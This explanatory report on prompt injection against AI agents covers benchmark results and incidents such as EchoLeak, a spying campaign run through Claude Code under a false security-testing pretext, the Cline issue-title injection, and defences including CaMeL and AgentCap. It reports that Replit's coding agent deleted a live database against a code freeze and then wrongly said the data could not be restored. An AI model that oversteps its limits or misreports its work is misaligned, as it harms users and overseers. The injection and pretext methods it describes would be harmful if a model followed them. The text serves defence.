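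The success rate of attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 3.6% with single prompts to 16.2% in conversations, and on GPT-5.4 from 2.7% to 24.7%, according to SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks*. But the rate for Amazon's Nova Micro fell from 64.9% to 30.9%, and Amazon's Nova 2 Lite had the lowest rate of all in conversations, at about 8%. Ranking the models by single-prompt results therefore gives a different order than ranking them by conversation results.

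In Cisco's tests, turning on reasoning for xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast cut the success rate of attacks in conversations from 88.3% to 43.5%. Cisco ran the models without the extra protections that a finished product may have, so its rates don't measure how often attacks on those products would succeed.

PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark from another security vendor, covers long office tasks such as analysing a bond portfolio. The company claims successful attacks on leading models from every provider, including Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, and says it knows of no other benchmark with a successful attack on that model. Vendors like Cisco and PromptArmor benefit when models look vulnerable, and developers benefit when their models look safe. Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI acknowledge that their latest models have already saturated commonly used robustness tests, which is one of the problems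 with developers' own results. A benchmark on which models still fail is more informative than a saturated one, whoever built it, provided that others can check what it counts as a successful attack.

### Whether prompt injection is nearly solved

The results for Opus 5 revived an old dispute over whether prompt injection can be solved. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* bases its headline on the finding of zero successful attacks in 129 scenarios, but also notes that OpenAI admitted in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved. The security expert Bruce Schneier described the same results more modestly in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026).

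The two sides are partly arguing about different claims. "Solved" in the headline means the failure rate was too low to measure in one set of tests. Those who call the problem unsolvable in general want a guarantee for every possible input. David C's argument about instructions and data applies to Opus 5 as much as to its predecessors, and better scores can't refute it. But the improvement is still just as useful to a firm that mostly faces attackers who reuse published attacks.

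The case for optimism is strongest against such attackers. On identical tests, Opus 5 failed far less often than a model released two months earlier, and auto mode stopped nearly all the browser attacks that still worked. If attackers have to develop a new method for each target, many will give up or choose an easier target. Further progress at this rate would make injection a minor problem for ordinary uses, just as spam filters have made junk mail tolerable without blocking all of it.

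A single planted email could be enough to make an AI model send out a confidential file, whereas a single spam message that gets through does little harm. An attacker can also put the same text on a public web page or send it to thousands of firms. Successful attacks cluster in certain settings, so the text may fail in most of the places it reaches but work often in a few.

Whether injection counts as nearly solved therefore depends on what the agent can do. A 2.0% chance of failure after 15 attempts may be good enough for an assistant that only summarises public web pages. But a firm that accepted the same figure for an agent able to send out its files would be relying on attackers to stop after 15 attempts and to use only the attacks in the benchmark.

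## Incidents in deployed systems

Incidents show what an agent could reach in a product that people were using, rather than in a scenario where testers chose the permissions and data. Four well-documented cases from 2025 and 2026 can be compared on what rules the model had, what defeated them, what the system could reach, and what stopped the harm or would have stopped it.

### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot closely resembles the mail assistant. It answers an employee's questions from the emails and files that the employee can open, including emails from strangers. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Labs, part of a security company, found that one email could make Copilot leak this material to an outsider. *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) gives the team's account. SecurityWeek's *'EchoLeak' AI Attack Enabled Theft of Sensitive Data via Microsoft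 365 Copilot* reports that Microsoft classified the flaw, CVE-2025-32711, as critical.

*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), a case study of the flaw, focuses on the protections around the model rather than its written instructions. A classifier screened incoming text for planted commands, a filter removed external links from Copilot's answers, and a browser policy allowed the page to load content only from approved domains. The classifier let the email through because it read like an ordinary business request to its human recipient. The link filter did not cover every format, and the approved domains included a Microsoft service that could pass data on to other sites. The employee only had to ask Copilot a question that brought the email into its input, without clicking anything.

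The filter and the browser policy were ordinary software, and both blocked simpler versions of the attack. The policy correctly enforced its rules, which permitted requests to approved domains. Those rules were not designed to prevent a leak through an approved service, so the data could still get out.

The people who found the flaw prevented harm by reporting it. Microsoft deployed a fix in May 2025, a month before the public announcement, and said it had no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw. In a blog post, Willison (2025) attributes such leaks to the combination of private data, text from attackers and a way to send data out. Removing any one of these would have prevented this leak, but would also have made the system less useful.

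Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case in which a prompt injection caused concrete data theft in a production system. This is an overstatement, because the only known thefts were the researchers' own tests. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes an earlier email injection against the same product that required the victim to click a link. It was reported in February 2024 and fixed that July. *Researchers Reveal Reprompt Attack Allowing Single-Click Data Exfiltration From Microsoft Copilot* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that another team disclosed a one-click attack on the consumer version of Copilot in January 2026. One of Copilot's safeguards against leaks applied only to the first request. Microsoft fixed each flaw, but each fix closed one particular route and left the model reading instructions and data in one stream.

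### Espionage under a false pretext

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a campaign in which the attackers were the AI's users, unlike the Copilot case, where the users were honest and the attacker was an outsider. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using Claude Code, its coding agent, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. Anthropic calls the group GTG-1002 and believes the Chinese state sponsors it. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions and estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps.

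Anthropic trains Claude to avoid harmful behaviour, so the operators had to get past that training. They claimed to work for legitimate security firms and said that Claude was helping with defensive tests. Their software also divided the attack into small technical tasks that each looked legitimate. Glukhov and colleagues had warned of a similar method, in which a user assembles a harmful result from harmless answers.

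The pretext exploited an exception that any reasonable rule must have, because security firms do break into computers with the owner's permission. A model usually can't check whether the owner has agreed, so it could apply its rule correctly to what the user has told it and still help a spy. Training it to recognise suspicious wording would not let it check for permission.

The attackers also controlled the tools. Claude worked through their software, which ran standard security programs against the targets' networks, and in some intrusions Claude reached internal databases and credentials. A firm can remove its own mail assistant's permission to send files, but Anthropic could not restrict what the attackers' software did with Claude's output and could only withdraw access to Claude.

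The sustained activity eventually triggered detection, which ended the operation, but some intrusions had already succeeded. Over ten days, Anthropic investigated, banned accounts as it identified them, and notified affected organisations. Claude's errors had also slowed the attackers, because it sometimes claimed to have credentials that didn't work or presented public information as a discovery. Anthropic is the only first-hand source for these events and names no victims. Its report gives no figure for the requests Claude refused, so readers can't tell from it how often the pretext failed.

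### A bug report that reached the release system

Cline is an open-source coding tool with about five million installations. In December 2025 its maintainers added an agent, built on Claude Opus 4.5, to respond to new issues, the bug reports and requests that people post on the project's GitHub page. *Clinejection*, by the security researcher Adnan Khan, shows that the prompt gave the model the role of first responder and included the title of each issue. Anyone with a GitHub account could write an issue title, and the agent could run shell commands on the computer it worked on.

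Khan tested the agent on a copy of the project, using a title that presented his command as a step the task required. Nasr and colleagues had found the same kind of pretext in many of their successful attacks. All of Khan's attempts succeeded, although participants in the second Gray Swan contest had succeeded in only 0.5% of theirs against the same model. Khan had picked a wording that worked, while the contest figure averages over everyone's attempts. The position of the text may also have mattered, because Cline's software inserted the title into the prompt itself. The stranger's words therefore reached the model under the same label as the maintainers' own, and ranking instructions by source could not separate them.

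The agent had permission only to read the code and write to issues, but it shared temporary storage with the program that published Cline's nightly versions. Someone who could run commands through the agent could tamper with that storage and obtain the credentials for publishing new releases.

Khan reported the problem on 1 January 2026 and got no substantive answer until he published it on 9 February. According to Cline's own account, *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026), the maintainers then removed the agent within 30 minutes but deleted the wrong credential, leaving an exposed one active. On 17 February someone used it to publish a version of Cline's command-line tool that also installed OpenClaw, a separate AI agent. The version was available for about eight hours. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) cites an estimate of about 4,000 downloads, which may differ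 from the number of machines compromised.

*Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (Bargury, 2026) reconstructs the events from public records. Bargury found that an unknown person had used the injection on Cline's real project in late January, before Khan's article, apparently after seeing Khan's public test copy. Cline's post-mortem does not identify who took the credential, so the evidence linking this injection to the February release comes mainly from Bargury's work. Rizwan says OpenClaw is legitimate software and that nobody's data was taken. Bargury thinks the evidence fits a researcher's demonstration better than a malicious campaign.

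Someone could have used the same access to send malware to Cline's users. The maintainers have since ruled out shell access for any future agent of this kind. That restriction would have blocked this method of attack regardless of how the model responded to the title. A reply to Khan's first report could also have prevented the release.

### The Replit deletion

An instruction can fail even without an attack. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the business community SaaStr, was building software with Replit's coding agent. He had told it not to change any code without permission, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025). During a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change anything, the agent deleted his live system's database.

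Tom's Hardware reports that when Lemkin asked the agent for an explanation, one of its replies was that it had "panicked instead of thinking". This is text the model generated after the event, not a diagnosis. The agent's statements about its own work were unreliable in any case. It told Lemkin he could not restore the database, but Fortune (2025) reports that he then recovered the data.

The task itself probably worked against the instruction. A coding agent keeps receiving error messages and test results, and each can make another action look necessary. The agent has to follow the rule at every step despite all of them. If an agent takes 1,000 actions and each has an independent 0.1% chance of breaking the rule, the agent has a 63% chance of breaking it at least once. An ordinary long task can therefore create the repeated chances of failure that an attacker would otherwise have to create.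 Developers also reported in 2026 that their own agents had exceeded their instructions.

The freeze was only an instruction in the conversation, and the agent still had access to the live database. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that such a deletion "should never be possible". The company began automatically separating development databases from live ones, improved its system for restoring data, and announced a mode in which the agent can plan but not act. The separation comes closest to making such a deletion impossible, because it does not depend on the agent following the freeze.

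### Demonstrations and attacks with victims

News reports often present a researcher's demonstration and a criminal's attack as the same kind of event. For example, *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) covers four research teams that broke AI agents in four different ways within ten days in July 2026. A demonstration proves that a working input exists and that a skilled person can find it. It is weaker evidence about how often attacks succeed, because researchers keep improving an attack until it works and rarely publish attacks that fail.

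An attack on real victims also shows that someone had the motive and opportunity to carry it out. In May 2026, people on the messaging service Telegram shared a way to get Meta's AI support assistant to reset the passwords of other people's Instagram accounts. Krebs on Security (2026) reported that vandals briefly defaced the Obama White House account. According to Roth's *Hackers likely hijacked over 20,000 Instagram accounts with Meta's AI chatbot*, Meta later told the state of Maine that attackers had likely taken over 20,225 accounts. The company attributed the takeovers to a software error. If its software let the assistant attach a new email address to an account without checking who owned it, there may have been no safety instruction for the attackers to defeat.

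The four main cases differ in the harm they caused. EchoLeak had no known victims, although a victim would have seen at most a broken image. Microsoft was better placed than its customers to look for traces, since the data would have passed through one of its services. GTG-1002 broke into organisations. Cline's users received software they had not asked for, but it was apparently harmless. Lemkin suffered a real loss that turned out to be temporary.

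### The missing denominator

One documented failure refutes a claim that a system can't fail that way. It can also show how far a failure spreads. A benchmark with simulated tools would probably not have included the storage that connected Cline's agent to its release system.

Incident reports do not provide a failure rate, because hardly anyone records the attempts that fail. If attackers make n attempts, a share p of them succeed, and a share d of the successes become public, then

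expected number of reports = n · p · d

Suppose that 10% of successful attacks become public, and that ten are reported in a year. That implies about 100 successful attacks, which could have come from 1,000 attempts with a success rate of 10% or from 10 million with a success rate of one in 100,000. Reports may increase because models have become easier to attack, because more agents are in use, or because more researchers are looking for flaws.

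Refusals become public mostly by accident. Pillar Security, a security vendor, describes a campaign in early 2026 in which an automated attacker targeted projects on GitHub. In one project, it planted instructions for Claude Code, which was reviewing proposed changes, and Claude Code refused them within 82 seconds. According to Pillar, no other safeguard in the campaign stopped an attack in progress. Cline's agent also ran on Claude Code, but there the injection succeeded. The two cases show that either outcome is possible, but they don't establish how often injections succeed.

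Researchers have begun to count the prompt injections planted on web pages. Google scans two to three billion pages a month and found 32% more malicious injections in February 2026 than in November 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026). Neither Google nor Forcepoint, a security company that ran its own search, found sophisticated coordinated campaigns. These scans count injections whether or not an agent has read them, and an injection has no effect until one does. Email is harder to survey from outside. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*, the security company Barracuda found phishing messages with hidden instructions for AI assistants but did not say how widespread they were. Ordinary businesses also plant such text. Alibaba Cloud had sent AI agents prompts that sought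 local data as an anti-abuse measure and said it would stop, according to The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026).

The number of attempts is rarely known for attacks on deployed systems, but *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant* (Irarrázaval, 2026) describes a public challenge in which over 6,000 emails failed to extract a secret. During the challenge, however, the assistant inferred that it was probably part of a security exercise.

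Companies that run agents could fill part of the gap by publishing how many planted commands they detected and how many of those the model followed. These counts would still omit undetected attacks like the EchoLeak email, which Microsoft's classifier missed.

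## Limits enforced outside the model

Websites once had a similar problem with SQL injection, an attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a command on the site's database. According to David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, these attacks peaked around 2010 and are now rare. The proper fix is a parameterised query, which sends the command and the user's text to the database separately so that the text never runs as a command, but language models have no equivalent.

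David C therefore compares a language model to a "confused deputy", the security term for a program that someone tricks into using its authority on their behalf. Developers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but he considers a language model "inherently confusable". He advises them to assume that an attacker can use whatever tools the model can, and to limit those tools with safeguards that don't involve an LLM. A simple inequality shows why this helps:

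expected harm ≤ P(subversion) × H

H is the worst harm that the surrounding software lets a subverted model cause. Training and filters reduce the first factor, and enforced limits reduce H.

If a targeted attack has a 5% chance of subverting the mail assistant, and a leak of all the firm's files would cost $10 million, the expected harm is up to $500,000 per attack. If the software lets a subverted assistant do nothing worse than send a foolish reply, at a cost of $1,000, the expected harm falls to at most $50. To achieve the same reduction by training, the developer would have to cut the 5% to 0.0005%. By the rule of three, showing a rate that low would take about 600,000 tests without a successful attack. Repeated attempts also push the probability of subversion towards 1, but they don't change the most harm a subverted assistant can do.

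### Fewer permissions

The oldest way to reduce H is least privilege, the principle that a program should have only the permissions its task requires. When an employee asks for a summary of the morning's mail, the assistant needs to read the inbox but not to send anything, so the software can leave out the send tool. A subverted model may still output a call to the missing tool, but no mail will be sent.

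Other tasks require sending. David C quotes a rule from an online discussion between the software developer Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes information from someone, its privileges drop to that person's. Under this rule, the mail assistant would lose access to the firm's files while it reads a stranger's email, because the stranger can't access them.

Meta's Agents Rule of Two (2025) is a similar rule of thumb. In any one session, an agent should be able to do at most two of three things: read untrusted input, access private data or sensitive systems, and change things or communicate with the outside. A task that needs all three requires human supervision. In *Prompt injection*, Willison (2025) covered the rule in the same post as the paper in which Nasr and colleagues broke 12 defences.

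The mail assistant has all three properties, so the firm would have to remove one in each session. For example, the assistant could read strangers' emails without access to files, or handle files while reading only internal mail. The rule is easy to apply but crude, because an agent without private data can still do damage if it reads strangers' messages and can delete things. The developers also have to know everything the agent can reach, including indirect routes like the shared storage in the Cline case.

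### One model to plan and another to read

*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposed a way to combine untrusted text with powerful tools. A privileged model receives the user's request and can call tools, while a quarantined model with no tools reads the untrusted text. An ordinary program, the controller, passes material between them.

If the employee asks for a summary of the latest email, the privileged model tells the controller to fetch the email and store it under a name, such as VAR1. The controller gives the text of VAR1 to the quarantined model and stores the resulting summary as VAR2. The privileged model then tells the controller to display VAR2. Because the privileged model handles only the names, not the text, a command planted in the email can spoil the summary but can't reach the model that controls the tools.

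The controller may pass on an answer from the quarantined model if the answer comes from a fixed list, such as eight categories of email. Even an attacker who completely controls that answer can transmit only three bits (log₂ 8).

Willison himself called the solution "pretty bad", because it makes assistants harder to build and less pleasant to use. Other researchers later found a flaw in it. If the task is to send Bob a document, and the quarantined model has to find his address in meeting notes, text planted in the notes can make that model return the attacker's address instead. The privileged model's plan stays the same, but the document goes to the attacker.

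### One malicious email in CaMeL

Debenedetti and colleagues (2025), at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich, discovered this flaw and designed CaMeL to remove it. CaMeL adds information-flow control, which labels data by origin and secrecy and blocks actions that would send the data where its labels forbid. The account below follows Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, and Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*.

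Suppose an employee asks the mail assistant to send the budget file to the firm's auditor, using the address in the latest email about the audit. That email is from an attacker, who gives their own address as the auditor's and tells any AI system reading the email to forward the whole inbox.

The privileged model receives the employee's request but not the email. It writes a plan in a restricted form of Python:

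```
mail = latest_email(topic="audit")
address = ask_reader("auditor's address", mail, EmailAddress)
budget = get_file("budget.xlsx")
send_email(to=address, attachment=budget)
```

An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the plan line by line. The first line fetches the attacker's email. The interpreter labels the email with its source and who may read it. The email came from an outside sender, so the interpreter treats it as untrusted.

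On the second line, the quarantined model reads the email. It can't forward the inbox, because it has no tools. The plan accepts only an email address as the model's answer, and the model returns the attacker's. The interpreter stores this answer as `address`, which inherits the email's untrusted label. The third line fetches the budget file, which is labeled as readable only by the finance staff and the auditor.

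The fourth line would send the file. Before the interpreter calls the send tool, it runs that tool's policy, a short function that receives the arguments and their labels and returns "allow" or "deny". One rule requires the recipient's address to come from a trusted source, and this address came from a stranger's email. Another requires every recipient to have permission to read the file, and the attacker does not. Either rule alone would block the message. The software could also ask the employee for approval.

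Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues (2026), in *APPA*, write such labels as a pair (R, t), where R is the set of permitted readers and t is the level of trust. When a program combines two pieces of data, the result has the label

(R ∩ R′, min(t, t′))

A report that combines the budget file with a stranger's email can therefore go only to people who may read both, and the software treats it as no more trustworthy than the email. The software doesn't need to detect attacks, so clever wording doesn't help the attacker. But it also can't tell when an email is genuine. If the real auditor had sent the latest email, her address would be just as untrusted, and the first rule would still block the message or ask for approval.

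In CaMeL, the block comes only after the earlier steps have run. Nikolaou and colleagues check the plan before any tool runs, by translating it into a finite set of states and testing rules such as

AG(send → recipient trusted)

AG means "in every state on every possible path". A program called a model checker searches for a path that breaks the rule. If it finds one, the planning model gets a description of that path and can repair the plan. This method also handles rules about order, such as requiring a manager's approval before a file leaves. It simplifies loops, so it may reject some safe plans.

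### Permissions that expire

CaMeL fixes the plan before the email is read. *AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) instead lets the agent choose each step as it goes and puts a check between the agent and its tools. Every tool call needs a capability token, a signed record that permits a particular action on a particular resource in the current session. In the paper's sample banking policy, the token for a money transfer is valid for one call and expires after 30 seconds.

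Software outside the model issues the token only if seven conditions hold. For example, the tool must be in the catalogue, and the new permission must not form a forbidden combination with others the agent holds. The most important condition for prompt injection is that sensitive arguments, such as the recipient of a payment, must appear in a trusted source like the user's request. The software therefore issues no token for a payment to an account number that appears only in a stranger's message.

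AgentCap also makes repeated attempts harder. Each agent starts with a trust score of 0.8, and every refused call cuts it by 30%, to 0.56, 0.39 and then 0.27. After the second refusal the agent loses its permission to change anything, and after the third it loses all its permissions. This follows David C's advice to watch for failed calls, since attackers usually have to refine an attack. However, an attacker who can make the agent propose three forbidden calls can disable it.

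How finely the software distinguishes sources greatly affects what it blocks. *LLM Agent Capabilities Should Follow Task Intent and Context Source* (Zheng, Zhang and Mao, 2026) assigns each part of a permission to one source. In its example, a user asks an agent to extract tables from two PDFs and post a report to a named code repository. The PDFs may supply the report's text, but only the user's request may name the repository. When the checker treated all sources as one trusted context, it wrongly accepted 3,593 of the 3,823 events it should have refused. The researchers tested it on replayed recordings of events and left full attacks and adaptive attackers to future work.

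### What a proof establishes

An enforced limit supports a claim about every case only if the software has no gaps, and information-flow control is easy to get wrong. *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) therefore introduces LLMbda, a small programming language for agents, and proves a theorem about every program written in it. These programs can call a model and run code that the model writes. Lean, a program that checks mathematical arguments, verified the proof.

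The theorem concerns noninterference, the property that hidden or untrusted data has no influence on results that should not depend on it. Take two starting states, A and B, that look the same to an observer who can see only some labels. They might be two inboxes that differ only in the text of a stranger's email, as seen by an observer who looks only at trusted values. Let μ_A(q) and μ_B(q) be the probabilities that a run ends with the visible result q. According to the theorem, there is an ω such that

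μ_A(q) ≤ ω(q) and μ_B(q) ≤ ω(q) for every q, with Σ ω(q) ≤ 1

The probabilities in μ_A or μ_B can add up to less than 1, because some runs produce no result, for example when a check stops them. If the runs from A and B always finish, both sets add up to 1. Then μ_A and μ_B must both equal ω, so the stranger's text doesn't affect the chance of any trusted result.

If only the runs without the attack are sure to finish, μ_A equals ω and μ_B(q) can't exceed μ_A(q) for any q. The attacker can make a legitimate message less likely to go out, but can't make any trusted result more likely. In general, the difference between the two sets of results has the limit

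½ Σ |μ_A(q) − μ_B(q)| ≤ ½ (d_A + d_B)

where d_A and d_B are the probabilities that a run produces no result. If the attack stops 10% of runs and all others finish, the limit is 5%.

Garby and colleagues call this property termination-insensitive probabilistic noninterference. "Probabilistic" means that the theorem compares probabilities, because a model's outputs are random, not that the guarantee holds only most of the time. The theorem therefore does not rule out mistakes that the model makes on its own. If the planning model attaches the wrong file in 1% of runs without an attack, it may do so in 1% of runs with one. The proof also assumes that the probability of each response depends only on the conversation, so it would not cover a service that carries memories from one conversation to the next.

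"Termination-insensitive" means that secret or untrusted data may affect whether a run finishes. Someone who can see whether a run finishes learns up to one bit from it. This is usually harmless, but a ten-digit account number contains about 33 bits, so 34 runs could be enough to reveal it.

Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL has this weakness. When a plan fails, a loop outside the interpreter tries again, and the labels don't cover that loop. Each attempt can reveal whether a check on secret data stopped the run, and the loop allows many attempts. They also found a leak that requires only one run. A plan sets a variable to "yes", changes it to "no" if a bank balance is below some threshold, and sends an email if the variable is still "yes". CaMeL marks the variable as secret only if the change happens. Otherwise, the variable keeps its public label, and the email reveals that the balance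 isn't below the threshold. An attacker who controls only emails can't write the plan, so they could probably exploit either leak only if the plan already had a suitable form.

LLMbda blocks the second leak and keeps retries inside the part of the system that the theorem covers. But its guarantee holds only if developers label every source correctly and put a check on every sensitive tool. A plan can also endorse an untrusted value, or relabel it as trusted. A second theorem shows that endorsement can't expose secrets, whatever the attacker writes. But the attacker can still influence any action that uses the endorsed value.

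### The cost in completed tasks

Garby and colleagues also measured what the checks cost. They ran CaMeL on the 16 banking tasks in the AgentDojo benchmark, three times each. With GPT-5.2, it completed 66.7% of the runs when its policy checks were off and 37.5% when they were on. They also report results for TypeGuard, a similar system, on tasks in the messaging program Slack. The table compares these with AgentCap's results on all of AgentDojo:

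| System and model | Tasks completed without the checks | With the checks | Attacks that succeeded with the checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, GPT-5.2 (banking) | 66.7% | 37.5% | 0 of 231 runs |
| CaMeL, MiMo-v2.5 (banking) | 70.8% | 37.5% | 0 of 357 runs |
| TypeGuard (Slack) | 71.4% | 38.1% | 0 of 105 |
| AgentCap, GPT-4o (all tasks) | 81.4% | 78.4% | 5.1% of 949 |
| AgentCap, GPT-5.4 (all tasks) | not stated | 7.2 points lower | 0 of 949 |

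The two systems are measured against different baselines, because CaMeL without its checks still separates planning from reading, while AgentCap is compared with an ordinary agent. The CaMeL figures also come from only 16 tasks, which gives a margin of error of more than 20 percentage points. But *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a competing system, reports a similar result for the whole benchmark. In its tests, an adapted version of CaMeL blocked all 629 attacks and completed 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, while SecureClaw completed 59. These results don't support the statement in *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) that CaMeL maintains "comparable task performance".

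With the policy checks off, attacks on CaMeL succeeded in only 5 of 622 runs across both models. Separating planning from reading stopped nearly all of the benchmark's attacks, and the checks, which halved the number of completed tasks, stopped the few that remained. In about two-thirds of the combinations of task and attack, the plan did not need the tool or file that the attack required. An attacker who studied the system would concentrate on the other third, where the checks are the main protection because the plan already contains the necessary step and only the recipient has to change.

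CaMeL fails some tasks because its planning model has to write code to handle a tool's output before seeing any of that output. The model therefore needs to know the output's format in advance. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) found that developers had to add these formats to the tool descriptions before CaMeL performed reasonably. Developers have to do this extra work only once for each set of tools.

Many other losses occur because labels can only become stricter. Once an ordinary agent reads a single email from a stranger, everything it produces afterwards is untrusted, and it may be unable to send anything for the rest of the session. APPA lets the agent read such an email in a temporary copy of the session. The copy can return only one of a fixed set of answers, and the main session keeps its old label. When a check blocks a call, the software also lists permitted ways to proceed, such as getting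 approval for that exact call. Kravchenko and colleagues report that agents completed 64.2% to 91% of tasks under APPA. No attack succeeded in 1,320 protected episodes, which puts the 95% upper confidence limit on the success rate at about 0.2% for attacks like those tested.

Endorsement, which marks untrusted data as trusted, lets an agent complete other tasks that its checks would block. Randori, an agent that Garby and colleagues wrote in LLMbda, can endorse untrusted data if it planned to do so before reading any. Using GPT-5.2 with its checks on, it completed 75% of the banking runs. Without endorsement, that rate fell to 62.5%, and the rate with another model fell from 64.6% to 54.2%. Attacks succeeded in 2 of 1,296 runs. In both, the user had asked the agent to pay a bill according to the instructions in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents.

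Most of these tests used the benchmarks' own attacks, not attacks designed against the system being tested. Some evidence from adaptive attacks comes from *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark that generates new attacks. *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (Fei, Fei and colleagues, 2026) reports that *AutoDojo* found defences built into the system around the model to be the most robust.

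### Where the limits fail

An enforced limit is only as good as its policy. Under AgentCap, the software enforced its rules correctly, but GPT-4o still had some failures, partly because the policy left some arguments unprotected and did not mark some fields as untrusted. Policies can also be too strict by accident. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao found that a customer-service policy prevented any agent from deleting a customer, because two of its rules contradicted each other.

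Broad permissions are a related problem, as with the approved domains in the EchoLeak case. If a rule lets the mail assistant write to anyone in the firm's address book, an attacker could still get it to send the budget file to a former supplier listed there. Someone has to keep such lists short and current, and Willison reports that the work of writing and maintaining policies is one of CaMeL's acknowledged limitations.

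Many systems ask a person for approval when the software can't decide. Willison predicted in 2023 that users would learn to click "OK" as fast as possible. He later noted that even Troy Hunt, a well-known security researcher, had fallen for a phishing email while jet-lagged. A limit that relies on approval no longer holds against every attack, because its reliability again depends on an error rate, in this case the person's. If the employee wrongly approves one malicious request in 20, an attacker who can trigger 20 requests has a 64% chance of getting at least one approved. Approval works better when requests are rare and show the exact recipient and file.

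Attackers can also put false content inside a permitted action. Kravchenko and colleagues note that a subverted model in one of APPA's temporary sessions can choose a false answer from the permitted set. For example, a stranger's email could make it classify a fraudulent invoice as "approved". *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) describes a system that checks each sensitive field, the effect of the action, and whether the action should happen at all. In 400 coding episodes, the system had 231 safe completions and no unauthorised actions. Santos-Grueiro notes that a properly authorised patch can still be wrong. Checks on tools also don't address cases where the harm is the text itself.

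Some information escapes through channels that the labels don't cover. For example, an observer might learn something from how long a run takes. Kravchenko and colleagues exclude such timing channels from their guarantees.

Another gap appears when a conversation approaches the model's maximum input length, because many agents then replace the earlier messages with a model-written summary. Fei and colleagues recorded 1,108 automatic summaries in the coding agents Claude Code and Codex, and in every case the agent's software inserted the summary as a message from the user. As a result, text from a stranger's email can reappear with the user's authority.

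This matters for systems such as Progent, in which a model derives a list of permitted actions from the user's request. Progent normally does this once per session. Fei and colleagues had it derive a new list for each request, because the agent completed only 12% of later tasks with a fixed list, compared with 68% with new ones. In one test, the user had stated which account should receive the rent, and a notice planted by the attacker gave a different one. After a summary, the new list permitted payment to the attacker's account in 91% of cases with one model and 59% with another, but it never did when the software used the user's own words.

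A better summary can't fully solve this. Let p_L be the probability that the system accepts a value from a legitimate record, and p_A the probability that it accepts one from a forged record. Fei and colleagues prove that any system that sees only the text, without reliable information about who wrote it, satisfies

p_L − p_A ≤ TV(P_L, P_A)

The right-hand side is the total variation distance, which measures how well anyone could tell the legitimate texts from the forged ones. If a forged notice looks exactly like a real one, the distance is zero, and the system accepts both equally often.

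Fei and colleagues therefore keep a record of who wrote what. Their software authenticates each user message when it arrives and passes the exact words to the program that derives the permissions, while the agent still works from the summary. An attacker can make this check fail, which blocks the agent, but can't add a permission. No attack succeeded in 40 episodes, so the true success rate could still be as high as about 7% (the 95% upper limit).

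### Whether the limits make agents useless

Critics can object that enforced limits stop an agent from handling tasks nobody planned for, which is what makes it valuable. Some designers openly concede this. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Willison, 2025) describes a paper whose designs deliberately prevent agents from solving arbitrary tasks. An assistant that completes only 37.5% of its tasks would also be hard to sell, and employees might switch to a tool without limits.

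But the size of the loss depends on the design. AgentCap's loss was 3 to 7 percentage points on AgentDojo, while CaMeL's checks caused a loss of about 30 on the banking tasks. AgentCap's developers consulted the benchmark's task descriptions when they wrote its policies, so a firm whose employees make unexpected requests would probably lose more. A firm can also apply strict limits only to actions that are hard or impossible to undo. The mail assistant could search, summarise and draft replies freely, and the check would apply only before a message with a confidential file leaves the firm.

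For some tasks, no policy can keep an agent both useful and safe. If the user wants the agent to pay whatever a file says, anyone who can change the file can direct the payment. The TypeGuard paper observes that many benchmark tasks involve flows "that no secure policy would admit". A policy that lets the agent complete such a task automatically also allows the attacker's version. The firm using the agent must either trust the file, ask a person to confirm the payment, or leave the task to people.

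### Whether a robust model makes the limits unnecessary

Some developers may prefer to wait for models that ignore planted commands, since the limits take work and block legitimate tasks. Recent progress partly supports this position. For example, single indirect injections against Claude Opus 5 succeeded 0.2% of the time.

Even so, a low success rate is not enough to protect an agent that receives many attacks and can cause serious harm. If each of 1,000 planted emails had an independent 0.2% chance of success, there would be an 86% chance that at least one succeeded. The firm would also have to retest whenever it changed the model or settings, and as attackers' models improved. A rule in the mail server stays the same through all these changes. It also applies when there is no attacker, as in the Replit case.

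A robust model and enforced limits work better together than either does alone. With AgentCap's policies, which were not specific to a model, 5.1% of the AgentDojo attacks succeeded with GPT-4o and none with GPT-5.4. The newer model's own resistance probably covered gaps in the policies. A robust planning model also proposes fewer forbidden calls, so users see fewer approval requests and have less reason to approve them without reading.

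Waiting for a better model is reasonable where H is already small, but the mail assistant can send out every file an employee can open.

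## When the answer itself is the harm

The mail server can protect a confidential file because sending it is a separate step after the model's output. If a chatbot explains how to make a chemical weapon, there is no later step to block. The user has what they wanted as soon as they read the answer, and the developer has no control over what they do in a laboratory. Taking away the chatbot's tools doesn't help, because the product's purpose is to show text to the user. Software that blocks only harmful text has to judge what the text means, which a rule about labels and recipients can't do.

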